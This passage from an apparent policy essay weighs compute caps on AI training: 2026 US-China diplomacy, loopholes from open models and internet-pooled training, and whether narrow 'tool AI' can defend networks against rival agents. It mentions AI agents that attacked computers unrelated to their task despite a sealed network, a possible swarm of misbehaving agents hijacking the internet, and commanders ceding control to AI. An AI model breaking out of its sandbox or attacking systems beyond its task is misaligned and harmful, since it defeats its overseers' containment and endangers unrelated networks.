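Aguirre's argument about superintelligence is also weaker for AI below the caps. An agent that breaks into foreign networks on command gives power to the government that runs it, even if the agent sometimes misbehaves. Governments could therefore accept his argument and still compete hard to build the best agents the caps allow.

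Their behaviour in 2026 suggests they have accepted little of it so far. On 12 September Amodei published his plan for slowing down, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed. China's state-backed *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The suspicion had some basis, because the same essay asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

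An equal cap might appeal to Beijing more than a slowdown combined with chip controls, because China, which is behind, could keep advancing until it reached the limit. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. That loss would make such an agreement easier for China to sign and harder for the United States.

Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Amodei also welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither the dialogue nor the hotline limits what anyone may build.

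A few days later President Trump met the heads of American technology companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large companies. A government that expected AGI to take away its power would hardly leave the matter to the companies building it. Aguirre himself thinks officials may not change their minds without a serious AI-caused disaster, though he hopes public education will be enough.

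### Open models and training over the internet

A cap can only limit the compute used to train future models, since it can't recall models that people have already downloaded. Aguirre's limit would allow open models trained with more than 300 times as much compute as Kimi K2. A developer's safeguards help little, because users can remove them. Someone also leaked a version of Llama 3.1 405B without safeguards before Meta officially released it with them.

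Running such a model takes few chips. Kimi K2 needs about 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so an agent that writes 50 tokens a second uses about 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s. By this simple count, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would exempt from monitoring could run about 500 such agents at 10 per cent utilisation. Aguirre's proposal would not require anyone to report a system of that size because of its computing speed. The owner could be a criminal group, a terrorist organisation or a small state that no treaty mentions.

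Groups without a data centre can also pool their chips over the internet to train a model. By the end of 2025 the largest such run had used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the biggest models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The compute used in these runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

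Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training over the internet will catch up with training in data centres this decade. Engineers can probably solve the problem of slow connections, but the networks are unlikely to attract enough chips. Epoch AI compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, and with the computers that run Bitcoin, and estimates that they could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer runs, that would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much training compute. Training across many small sites is also less efficient, and a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result.

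The estimated room for growth would take internet training runs from 6 × 10^23 FLOP to between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^27. The low end is well below Aguirre's cap of 10^27 and the high end is three times the cap, so internet training is not an immediate threat to it. MIRI's limit of 10^24 is under threat because Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, was already performing 9 × 10^17 operations a second, enough to exceed that limit in 13 days. MIRI's draft would make such a run illegal, but inspectors would have to find thousands of participants in many countries, some with only a chip or two at home.

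### Whether tool AI is enough for defence

Even if every country obeyed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a rival's army could lawfully run agents that could probably attack computer networks as well as an expert. A country that limited itself to tool AI would have to defend against them.

Aguirre thinks developing AI tools would make a country safer than racing to AGI. He wants the US government to start an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable AI. It would develop the chip controls, find ways to prove that an AI system has a particular feature, such as a working off switch, and fund both scientific research that uses AI and the rewriting of vulnerable software. He accepts that "good" AI might be able to contain hostile agents, but only if people gave it so much authority that they lost control of it too.

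Aguirre's definition of a tool allows a narrow system to act alone, so a program could cut an infected computer off from the network within seconds. A passive system could search millions of lines of code for weaknesses and list them for engineers to repair. He would also let developers combine several limited systems into a more capable one, as long as people could follow and control what the whole system did.

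The best reply to Aguirre comes from his own account of competition. He describes a military commander whose adversary uses AI to make decisions. To keep up, the commander has to hand more and more decisions to AI, and ends up doing little except approving them. The caps don't remove this pressure, because they let the adversary keep its agents. If each attempt took as long and cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in in AISI's test, 10,000 agents could make about 45,000 attempts a day for a little over $2 million. Narrow defences might stop familiar attacks but miss new ones, and people could not investigate every warning in time.

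Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems, as Aguirre hopes. They expect a dangerous period before then, when AI can already carry out the attacks but the systems are not yet all secure. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents might take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Governments could not rewrite the software of power grids and banks in that time.

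During this period, a defender would probably prepare best by running equally capable agents against its own networks and fixing the weaknesses they found. It could run the agents in a sealed copy of the network and have people review each fix before applying it. The agents would be autonomous, general and expert, but Aguirre would still call them tools if their makers could state and justify a probability of failure. Nobody can yet do that for the strongest models. A promise to keep them in a sealed network is not enough, as shown by the agents that attacked computers unrelated to their task.

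For some other threats, matching the rival's AI would not help either. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible case in which attack stays much easier than defence. An AI that can design a deadly virus does not protect its owner from someone else's virus. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection might protect them, and narrow tools can help with all three. If these defences aren't enough, a country has to deter the attack or help prevent anyone from building AI that makes it possible. Deterrence doesn't require more powerful AI, while prevention would require a much lower cap.

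The case for autonomous defenders is strongest for computer networks, where they could find weaknesses before an attacker does. Aguirre's licences would hinder their use, because developers would first have to guarantee that they are safe, while a foreign army could run its own agents without meeting that standard. A government could exempt its armed forces, but much of what a rival would attack belongs to power companies, hospitals and banks, which would need the same protection.
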